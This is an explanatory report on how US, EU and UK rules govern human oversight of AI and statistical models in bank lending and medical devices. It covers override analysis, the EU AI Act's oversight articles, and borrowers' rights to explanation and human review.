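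On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework for its own examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic tools that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC used AI to help write it and says a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The framework covers both case review and the monitoring of tools that act on their own. People who monitor these tools should have the authority and "practical ability" to intervene, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). How closely people need to be involved depends on the possible consequences, whether staff can reverse the action, and the number of cases.

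The framework creates no requirements or expectations for banks, but a cautious bank may respond much as if it did, because it shows what an examiner might ask.

### Human judgement in European rating models

European law is stricter about a narrower group of models, the rating models that some banks have permission to develop and use to estimate the risk of their own loans when calculating how much capital they must hold. Capital is funds from a bank's owners that can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more of it. A model that makes borrowers look too safe lets the bank hold too little capital, so supervisors have a strong interest in how the model works.

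Article 174 of the EU's 2013 capital regulation requires these models to have good predictive power and no material biases. The bank must vet the data, use data that represent its actual borrowers, and validate the model regularly. The article also requires human review aimed at finding and limiting errors that come from the model's weaknesses. Under Article 172(3), the bank must document when staff may override the model's inputs or outputs and who approves this, record each override, and analyse how the overridden loans perform. The analysis must include the results of each responsible person. This wording predates the EU's 2024 amendments. None of the medical rules described so far requires hospitals to assess each doctor's overrides in this way.

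The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed standards for EU banks, also wants the before-and-after comparison mentioned earlier. A bank can take the model's original grade and the final grade for every borrower, wait a year, and see which set better separated the firms that defaulted from those that didn't. A common measure is the share of all pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter in which the defaulter had the worse grade. If the model's grades ranked 78% of pairs correctly and the final grades only 75%, the officers' changes made the ratings less accurate.

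Under EBA guidelines, banks must also include overrides when they estimate the default rate for each grade. Suppose the model puts 100 firms in a grade and 2 default. Officers upgrade another 25 firms into that grade, and these default at a rate of 6%. The whole grade then has a default rate of 2.8%, and the bank has to base its capital on this rate rather than on the 2% for the firms the model put there. Overly optimistic upgrades therefore raise the bank's capital requirement, even if nobody identifies the officers who made them.

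Supervisors also check the models. Under EU standards reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, they should be able to run extra tests if they doubt that a bank meets the requirements. A bank needs permission before materially changing a rating model. According to the EBA (2026), it must notify the supervisor of some smaller changes at least two months in advance, and the supervisor can use that time to reclassify the change as material. This advance review is the closest bank supervision comes to the FDA's examination of medical devices before sale.

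### Six defaults among fifty overrides

Article 172 concerns ratings rather than decisions to lend, but a bank can analyse overridden refusals in much the same way. Suppose a model refuses loans to 200 small firms in a year. Loan officers reverse 50 of the refusals, and 6 of those borrowers default, a default rate of 12%.

Whether that is too high depends on the terms of the loans. Say each loan is for $100,000. The bank earns $4,000 if the firm repays and loses $46,000 if it defaults. It breaks even at the default rate p for which

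p × 46,000 = (1 − p) × 4,000,

which gives p = 8%. At 12%, the bank earned $176,000 on the 44 loans that firms repaid and lost $276,000 on the other 6, so the overrides cost it $100,000. The officers were right about 44 firms and wrong about 6, and the bank still lost money, because a bad loan costs 11.5 times as much as a good one earns. A simple count of correct and incorrect overrides would have made the officers look excellent.

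The evidence against the officers' overrides is rather weak, though. They would have broken even with 4 defaults instead of 6. If their true default rate were 8%, the break-even rate, there would still be a 21% chance of 6 or more defaults among 50 loans. With 24 defaults among 200 overrides, the observed rate would also be 12%, but the chance of a result at least that bad, at the same true rate, would be only about 3%.

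This is a problem for the EU requirement to assess each person. An officer with ten overrides and two defaults has a default rate of 20%, well above break-even. But an officer whose overrides carry a true default risk of 8% would have at least two defaults in ten about 19% of the time. A bank that disciplined officers on such figures would punish many of them for bad luck, and the rest would probably stop overriding. The bank could instead pool several years of results, or review the written reasons for each override as well as the outcome.

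### Refusals have no outcome

The officers let 150 of the model's refusals stand. The bank never lent to those firms, so it has no loan outcomes to compare with the model's predictions and cannot tell from its own data whether the officers chose well.

The bank's records fit three possibilities equally well for what would have happened had it lent to all 150. If 30 of them (20%) would have defaulted, the officers were good at finding the safer firms among the refusals, though not quite good enough to make a profit. If 18 (12%) would have defaulted, the officers did no better than picking firms at random. If only 6 (4%) would have defaulted, the officers picked unusually risky firms, and the model was also wrong to refuse the group, since 12 defaults among all 200 firms is a 6% rate, below break-even.

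The same gap appears when an officer refuses a firm that the model would have approved. Banks can therefore measure how well officers override the model only when the officers are more generous than it is, which gives an officer who wants a clean record an incentive to refuse doubtful applicants.

A radiologist is better placed to learn whether her decision was right. If she dismisses a flag and the patient has cancer, the tumour will usually be discovered eventually. Medical outcomes are not always this clear, because treatment can prevent the event that a tool predicted, but dismissing an alert does not normally remove the evidence of whether it was correct.

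Banks have two partial remedies. They can use credit-bureau data to see how refused firms fared with other lenders, although the firms that found another lender are probably safer than those that didn't. Or they can lend to a random sample of the firms they would normally refuse. This gives much better evidence, but the bank would lose $180,000 on the terms above if 6 of 30 such firms defaulted.

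### Machine learning, Britain and Singapore

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It accepts machine learning in rating models if the bank can adequately explain the model and if better performance justifies the added complexity. According to *ECB Guide to internal models*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, the ECB also expects a controlled register of models, documentation that people can understand without the developers' help, and structured controls on inputs that rest on human judgement. The US agencies are more flexible, accepting that for some models, measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical than assessing the underlying theory.

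In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its model-risk principles in a 2023 supervisory statement, SS1/23. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA expects each bank to sort its models into tiers by risk, have them validated independently, and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Naming a senior manager goes further than US guidance, which calls for defined responsibilities but lets banks decide who holds them.

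The PRA's definition of a model also includes methods with qualitative outputs. SR 11-7 required quantitative output, and SR 26-2 likewise refers to "quantitative estimates". A credit memo written by a language model can therefore count as a model's output in the UK, but in the United States it falls outside the guidance on two grounds.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed separate guidelines for managing the risks of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, at all financial institutions. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Impact includes effects on customers, so the emergency-loan model that is immaterial to a large US bank could rank high in Singapore. The MAS would expect stronger controls for riskier uses, including human oversight and testing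 before deployment.

### Is strict validation worth the delay?

The OCC presented SR 26-2 as part of an effort to reduce "unnecessary burden". *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, published in American Banker, argues that SR 11-7 guarded against the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. While validators examine a new model, the bank keeps using the old one, which may be worse.

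Whether validation is worth the delay depends on how often it catches a serious flaw. Suppose a bank lends $100 million a month, loses 46% of each loan that defaults, and has a new model that would cut the default rate from 3% to 2.7%. Each month of delay then costs about $138,000 in avoidable losses, so six months of validation costs $828,000. But if the new model has a hidden flaw that raises defaults to 4%, using it for a year costs about $5.5 million more than keeping the old one. On these rough figures, validation pays for itself if it catches such a flaw in more than about 13% of new models.

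Validation records would show how often this happens, but banks rarely publish them. The calculation also leaves out customers a flawed model wrongly rejects, and assumes monitoring would take a year to find the flaw. For a model with few borrowers and little money at stake, six months of validation would be hard to justify.

This argument supports doing less work on minor models, which both versions of the guidance allow, but it is a weak reason to leave out a whole technology. Banks may not have wanted that either. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, asked regulators for "tactical, common-sense enhancements" to the existing guidance and said the guidance's principles should apply to banks' adoption of AI (CBA, 2025).

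The agencies' defenders reasonably reply that generative AI changes too quickly for any fixed framework. A validation method designed for a model that stays the same for a year does not suit a vendor's language model that changes every few weeks. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need to ensure these systems operate safely.

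But banks might start using these tools for important decisions before the agencies settle their position. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the OCC expected in the spring that banks might extend generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions", and that it named validation as one of the unsolved problems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers have to sort out many of the risks themselves. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general would prefer Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

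The critics' best evidence is the OCC's own November framework, which suggests rating a tool by the consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. It notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the agencies drew the April boundary in the wrong place, because SR 26-2 covers a machine-learning score that a loan officer checks but not an agent that could refuse the loan by itself.

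## What does the EU AI Act add to medical and banking rules?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds duties on human oversight to the existing European rules on medical devices and bank models. The Act places its main safety duties on categories of AI system it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the maker of a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to appoint people who are able to oversee it.

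Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July, postponed both until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the tool.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 lists five things that people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in this table are not part of the Act.

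| The reviewer must be able to | Software that marks tumours on mammograms | Model that scores applicants for personal loans |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Knows that it misses more tumours in dense breast tissue | Knows that it has little data on recent immigrants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembers that an unmarked area may still contain a tumour | Remembers that a good score may rest on a wrong income figure |
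| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether "8 out of 10" is a probability or a ranking | Knows that 6% means about six defaults among 100 similar borrowers |
| Decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Calls back a patient whose scan has no marks | Approves an applicant whom the model would refuse |
| Intervene in the tool's operation or stop it safely | Switches off the marks and reads scans without them | Suspends the score and sends applications to loan officers |

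Understanding a tool's limits and interpreting its output are close to what the FDA means by independent review. But an American developer can avoid device regulation by making that review possible, while a European developer must support it and also follow device law.

The EU AI Act's power to stop a system has no counterpart in the FDA's criterion. When a tool only gives advice, stopping it is safe if the work can continue without it. If a hospital has cut its radiology staff because software now does half of the reading, the remaining staff may be afraid to use the stop button.

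The Act mentions automation bias by name, particularly for tools that give people recommendations. It doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which was more common in the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled. A warning about automation bias could make this mistake more frequent. The reviewer in the earlier example corrects 60% of a tool's errors and overturns 4% of its good advice. If a warning raised these figures to 70% and 6%, and the tool erred in 5% of cases, the error rate after review would rise from 5.8% to 7.2%, even though the reviewer would catch more of the tool's errors.

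Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, but they need not approve each output. (The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people generally have to confirm a match.) A lender could therefore refuse loans automatically and still comply with Article 14, as long as its staff could monitor the system, reverse its decisions and stop it. A refused consumer's right to human intervention comes from other laws.

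Article 14 doesn't set a measure of success for human oversight or require providers to count the errors that reviewers add and remove. A regulator might still argue that oversight can't be effective if reviewers add more errors than they remove.

### What the maker does and what the hospital or bank does

Under Article 14, the provider either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies ones for the deployer to carry out. Suppose a maker of mammogram software finds in testing that radiologists accept more wrong marks after two hours of continuous reading. It could make the software hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded her own opinion. It could also use the instructions to recommend a break every two hours, which only the hospital can add to the rota.

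Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. But the article also lets deployers organise their own resources, so it is unclear how far a provider can use its instructions to dictate a hospital's staffing.

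The Act makes the provider responsible for much of the information that a reviewer needs, and the deployer responsible for the reviewer's competence and authority. The deployer must give the reviewer enough time only if the "support" that the Act requires includes time. The Act does not address the reviewer's motive to review carefully, so a bank could comply with Article 26 while paying its loan officers by the number of applications they process.

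In a hospital, the deployer is normally the institution rather than the doctor. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national representatives that advises on EU device law, distinguishes the AI Act's "deployer" from the "user" in device law, who is the health professional or lay person operating the device (MDCG, 2025, joint guidance with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board). The hospital must therefore arrange oversight, even if professional ethics makes the radiologist responsible for the diagnosis. A bank that develops its own credit model is both provider and deployer, and must meet both articles.

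Article 4 already applies to AI tools at every level of risk. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to make sure that their staff, including reviewers, knew enough about AI. The July amendment weakened this duty, so they must take measures to support their staff's knowledge but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the amendment, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort.

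### Which tools are high-risk

A medical tool usually becomes high-risk through product law. It qualifies if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside organisation called a notified body to assess it. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need this assessment, but most in class I do not. EU device law generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so the Act will cover most clinical decision-support tools.

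Other tools are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use. The listed uses include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not companies; assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance; and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the entry on credit excludes detecting financial fraud.

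| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software that marks tumours on scans | Yes | Device that needs outside assessment |
| Similar software that a hospital builds for its own use under the in-house exemption | No | Exempt from outside assessment |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | Listed use |
| Score for a personal loan | Yes | Listed use |
| Score for a limited company | No | The list covers only individuals |
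| Alerts about card fraud | No | Exception for fraud detection |
| Pricing of health insurance | Yes | Listed use |
| Pricing of car insurance | No | Not on the list |

The Act's high-risk rules would not apply to the bakery's loan application if the bakery were a company. They probably would if it were a sole trader, because the bank would in effect be assessing the baker.

Some of these gaps are hard to justify given the harm the tools can do. A false fraud alert can block the account a customer uses to pay rent, and so can a false alert from money-laundering detection software, which is also not on the list. A tumour detector that a hospital builds itself can miss a cancer as easily as a commercial one. The Act does apply if the hospital builds its own triage tool, because triage is on the list whether or not the tool needs a notified body.

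A provider can also argue that its tool is not high-risk even though its use is listed, for instance because the tool only does preparatory work. Software that copies an applicant's income from payslips into a form might qualify. The provider must document its reasoning and register the tool. Providers of tools that profile individuals, such as credit scores, cannot make this argument.

Before a medical device such as the mammogram software is sold, the notified body that assesses it must also check that its design meets the human oversight requirements of Article 14. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment, so the maker of a credit score certifies its own compliance. The loan model's oversight features will therefore have no independent check unless a banking supervisor happens to examine them.

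### When the duties begin

The original Act would have applied these duties to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products a year later. The European Union moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A triage tool that is also a medical device belongs to both groups. The amended Act clarifies that the tool follows the assessment procedure for devices, but the article on dates does not settle which date applies. A careful maker would therefore plan for the earlier date.

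Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model rather than to each copy. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same design in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Deployers are exempt too, so a bank that buys a copy in 2030 would have no duty under Article 26 to appoint competent overseers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and this deadline may apply to tools made for some public hospitals.

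This exemption gives banks a reason not to rebuild models whose predictions have become worse. Banking rules push them to rebuild, but a rebuilt model may count as a significant change and bring the bank under the AI Act. Some banks may prefer to make small adjustments to the old model instead. Device makers have the same incentive when their software needs retraining on images from newer scanners.

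### Banking law: no contradictions, but little relief

On 21 November 2025 the EBA published a mapping of the Act against EU banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. Four days later the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance. Both documents favoured applying the Act in proportion to the risk and without unnecessary burdens.

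The lack of contradictions between the two sets of rules means that a bank can obey both, but obeying one doesn't necessarily satisfy the other. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that the two frameworks do not fit together seamlessly. Under the Act, a bank that follows financial law's rules on internal governance automatically meets the duty to monitor a high-risk system, and it can keep the system's logs with its other financial records. The Act has no similar provision for human oversight under Article 14 or for the duty to appoint competent people. The EBA's mapping could not add one, because only legislators can change the Act.

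The overlap varies from model to model. The Act's preamble excludes from the high-risk class systems that EU law provides for calculating a bank's capital requirements. But the EU's capital rules also require a bank to give its internal ratings an essential role in approving credit. A model that rates individual borrowers can therefore be outside the high-risk class when the bank uses it to calculate capital and inside it when a loan officer considers the score in deciding whether to approve a loan.

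A bank using such a model already has to follow the capital regulation's rules on human judgement and overrides. Some of this work, such as documenting the model's weaknesses, will also help the bank comply with the AI Act. The Act will add other requirements, including training on automation bias and a way to stop the tool safely.

Banking rules and the AI Act also protect different people. Suppose a model underestimates the income of seasonal workers and refuses many who would have repaid. The bank loses a little profit, but its capital is safe, so a bank supervisor has little reason to worry. The bank also has no loan outcomes for the refused applicants that would reveal the mistake. But the AI Act's oversight duty aims to limit risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, which gives the bank a reason to look for such a pattern.

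Article 27 will also require a bank to assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe how it will carry out human oversight before it first uses a credit score for individuals. Since July, the bank can refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. A hospital will not need this fundamental rights assessment for a tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

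### Medical devices: two laws for one tool

Device makers face a similar overlap, but in their case both laws govern the design of the product. According to MDCG, the laws in effect apply "simultaneously", with the Act supplementing device law, which covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address those specific to AI. A maker can use one set of technical documents for both laws and add the Act's human oversight requirements to its existing quality system. The guidance, which isn't legally binding, strongly encourages makers to combine the work this way.

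Device makers wanted more than combined paperwork. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. High-risk products in Section A must meet the Act's requirements directly. For those in Section B, the requirements generally take effect only if the Commission writes them into the law for that product, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Under the proposal, the Commission would update the requirements in device law, "taking into account" the AI Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*.

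Parliament tried to make the same move earlier, through the regulation that postponed the Act's dates. Medical Device Network (2026) reports that Parliament voted for the change by a large majority on 26 March 2026. The Council, which represents member states' governments, wanted both laws to keep applying. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, acknowledged that the Council's position had prevailed. The final regulation moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

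The proposal to revise device law is still under consideration, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the overlap to be settled mainly through it. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament plans to vote in December 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text, so for now medical devices remain directly under the Act.

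### One common rule or separate sector rules?

The industry argues that a second set of requirements repeats work without making patients safer. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker already has to demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. MedTech Europe argues that a separate assessment of the AI would duplicate this work without adding a meaningful check.

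In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), Health Action International objected to Parliament's amendments in the spring, arguing that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose the duties that make the label meaningful. The organisation did not think that copying the Act's requirements into medical device law would solve this problem.

The industry has a good case on clinical evidence and monitoring, because device law already covers both and a notified body that knows pathology is better placed to judge them than a general AI regulator. Its case is weaker on human oversight. Device law requires makers to reduce the risk of mistakes in use, for example by designing clear screens, but it has no explicit equivalent to the list in Article 14 of the AI Act.

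Both sides concentrate on manufacturers' duties, but losing the hospital's duties might matter more. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the Act applies to products in Section B. When the EU moved machinery to Section B, it told the Commission to carry over the design requirements and several of the provider's duties, but not the deployer's duty to appoint competent people. If legislators treated medical devices the same way, a manufacturer might still have to provide an override button while no EU rule on AI required the hospital to give anyone the training and authority to use it. Device law is poorly suited to imposing that duty because it mainly regulates manufacturers.

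The capital regulation requires banks to compare overrides with results, which is closer to measuring whether oversight works than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act. The requirement exists because bank supervisors care about loan losses, and the same priority leaves a seasonal worker who is refused a loan with little protection. A cross-sector rule like Article 14 is useful mainly where the sector's regulator has no strong reason of its own to act.

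The choice is also less stark because the Act generally leaves enforcement to the authorities that already supervise banks and medical devices. They could use their own expertise to judge how a tool is overseen while applying a rule common to both sectors.

The July regulation contains a compromise along these lines. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives at least equivalent protection, so that makers can be relieved of particular duties under the Act. The Commission can limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. This seems better than moving medical devices to Section B, because makers could avoid duplicate work while hospitals would still have to appoint people capable of overseeing the tool. It will be difficult to show that device law gives equivalent protection on human oversight, because MDCG found that it does not explicitly address the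 risks specific to AI.

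## When can a refused borrower ask for a human decision?

In Europe, a refused borrower's right to have a person review her case comes from data protection and consumer credit law, not from the AI Act. In the United States, she has a right to be told the reasons for the refusal but no right to human review.

Suppose a woman applies online for a €3,000 loan to repair her car. The lender's model gives her 580 points, 20 below the minimum, and she receives a refusal within seconds. The model is an autonomous tool, meaning that its output takes effect without case review. Her credit record still shows a €400 bill she paid last year as unpaid. With a correct record, she would have scored 640.

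### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right works as a prohibition, so it applies even if the borrower does not object.

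As an exception, a lender can automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the borrower, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. In all three cases the lender can refuse the car loan automatically, but she must then be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU made it much harder for lenders to avoid these rules by buying the score from another company and having an employee confirm each refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

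The Court of Justice held that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumers with a low score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated it.

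The agency therefore needs its own exception and must offer the borrower human intervention. Someone at the agency can correct a mistake like the paid bill, but can do less for a borrower with a new job or an unusual contract, because only the lender can decide how much weight to give those circumstances.

### What an explanation must contain

A borrower can't contest a score effectively unless she knows what produced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The agency that made the assessment later sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. Its only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

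The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The agency must give this explanation even when its model is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the car loan, the lender could say that without the unpaid bill the applicant would have scored 640 and passed.

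Agencies can't refuse an explanation simply by calling their method a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the borrower may see. An Austrian law that generally put business secrets ahead of access to such information was incompatible with the GDPR.

The case also shows that these rights can take years to enforce. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that ruling over a €10 phone contract. Most borrowers would benefit more from a right to a quick review by the lender than from one they have to pursue through the courts.

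### A proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal no longer treated the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments were also cautious, and a compromise text from April, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but eased the exception for contracts. Under the text's preamble, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

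A human can nearly always assess a loan application, so on a strict reading automation is hardly ever necessary. The compromise would settle this question for online lenders and make it easier for them to refuse applications automatically, but borrowers would keep the right to ask for a human decision afterwards.

None of this is law yet, so Article 22 still applies in its original form. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027.

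### The new right for consumers

Since 20 November 2026, EU consumers should also have a right written specifically for credit. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on such processing. The directive therefore applies even when a loan officer studies the score carefully before refusing, a case that Article 22 may not cover.

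Under Article 18(8), the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also give the lender her own view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell her without delay and inform her of the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and how to contest the result.

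The article sets no deadline for the review and does not require a different employee to carry it out. Under the article, a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed, so the reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy. If the borrower proves that she paid the €400 bill, the reviewer can correct the assessment and approve the loan. The lender can't later use its own poor assessment as grounds to cancel the loan unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information, so it has a reason to check her evidence properly.

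The directive covers loans of up to €100,000, including loans below €200 and "buy now, pay later" purchases, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). Mortgages have their own directive. An ordinary phone contract like CK's is not credit if the customer pays for the service as she uses it, so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR. A baker borrowing for his business would not count as a consumer. The GDPR would protect him if he borrowed as a sole trader, but it would give his company no rights.

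The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025. France did so by an ordinance in September 2025. Germany had only a government draft at the end of October, and *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers* (Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, 2026) bases its legal analysis on that draft. If a country is late, a borrower generally can't enforce the directive against a private lender, because directives bind states rather than companies. The GDPR, by contrast, applies directly throughout the EU.

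### Britain: automation first, safeguards afterwards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A British lender can now refuse a loan automatically without meeting one of the three exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. This could affect lenders that analyse bank transactions, since a payment to a clinic may reveal an illness.

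The lender must still tell the applicant about the automated decision and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For the car loan, she has much the same rights as under the GDPR. The main difference is that she can no longer object to the automation itself.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, so it is less certain in Britain than in the EU that an agency's score can itself be the decision.

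British law also has no equivalent of the word "involves" in the EU's directive. If a British loan officer has genuinely considered the application, data protection law does not entitle the borrower to appeal to a second person.

### The United States: reasons without a reviewer

In American law, the duty to explain a refusal applies whether or not the decision was automated. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, the notice, called an adverse-action notice, must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the minimum score.

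The lender must identify which of the model's factors were the main reasons for the refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B allows it to do this by, for example, comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. The figures below for the car loan are made up.

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | 110 | 170 | 60 |
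| Time in current job | 120 | 145 | 25 |
| Income | 170 | 160 | None |
| Existing debt | 180 | 130 | None |
| Total | 580 | 605 | 25 |

The notice would list unpaid bills first and time in her current job second. It doesn't have to show how many points she lost for each factor or what would have changed the result. So she would learn that the bill mattered, but not that correcting it would have been enough.

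If the lender used a report from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The agency usually has 30 days to investigate. She can then apply again with a corrected record. Federal law never requires the lender to have a person reconsider the refusal. Disputing the report works reasonably well when the record is wrong, but it is little help to someone whose record is accurate and whose circumstances the model doesn't take into account.

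The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't use an AI model so complex that the lender is unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It also said a lender can't tick the nearest reason on a standard form if the real one isn't listed. These duties would remain if the bureau withdrew the circulars, because they only interpreted existing law. Neither the Act nor Regulation B makes an exception for AI.

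A bank that refuses a loan based on a language-model memo still has to state its actual reasons, even though SR 26-2 does not cover such memos. This could be difficult, because the reasons in the memo are not necessarily the ones that determined the model's recommendation.

American law is more generous in one respect, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers business loans. A bakery that is a company can use the Act to find out why a bank refused it a loan, but the European rights described here would not help it.

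### When is human involvement real?

In the SCHUFA case, the evidence that banks drew strongly on the score was that a low score nearly always led to refusal. The Court did not set a percentage. Checking how often low scores lead to refusal is a sensible way to find out which company should explain the result, but a high rate of agreement between the score and the bank's decision does not show whether the employee reviewed the cases carefully.

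European data protection authorities use a different test in their 2018 guidelines. They ask whether the person reviewing the decision has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data.

| What the lender's employee does | Real involvement? |
|---|---|
| Confirms 200 refusals in ten minutes | No: three seconds per case is too short to consider anything |
| Runs the model again on the same credit record | No: the result will be 580 again |
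| Sees that the bill was paid, but may not approve any score below 600 | No: the employee has no power to change the outcome |
| Asks for proof of payment, corrects the record and approves the loan | Yes |
| Asks for proof, finds that the bill is still unpaid and confirms the refusal | Yes |

The last two rows have opposite outcomes, and only a record of what the employee looked at would distinguish the last row from the first. A lender that wants to prove its reviews are genuine should therefore keep the evidence the employee requested and the reasons for the decision, as well as the result.

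The SCHUFA reasoning might also matter in hospitals, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers patients too and restricts automated decisions based on health data especially tightly. The issue does not normally arise because a clinician makes the decision. But if a hospital's clinicians followed a purchased risk score in almost all cases, a patient could argue that the score was itself the decision. The Court was dealing only with credit, so its ruling does not settle whether that argument is correct.

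### What review costs an instant lender

Lenders can reasonably object that people choose online loans because they are fast, and that human review adds time and cost. How much it adds depends on whether a person reviews every refusal or only those that borrowers contest.

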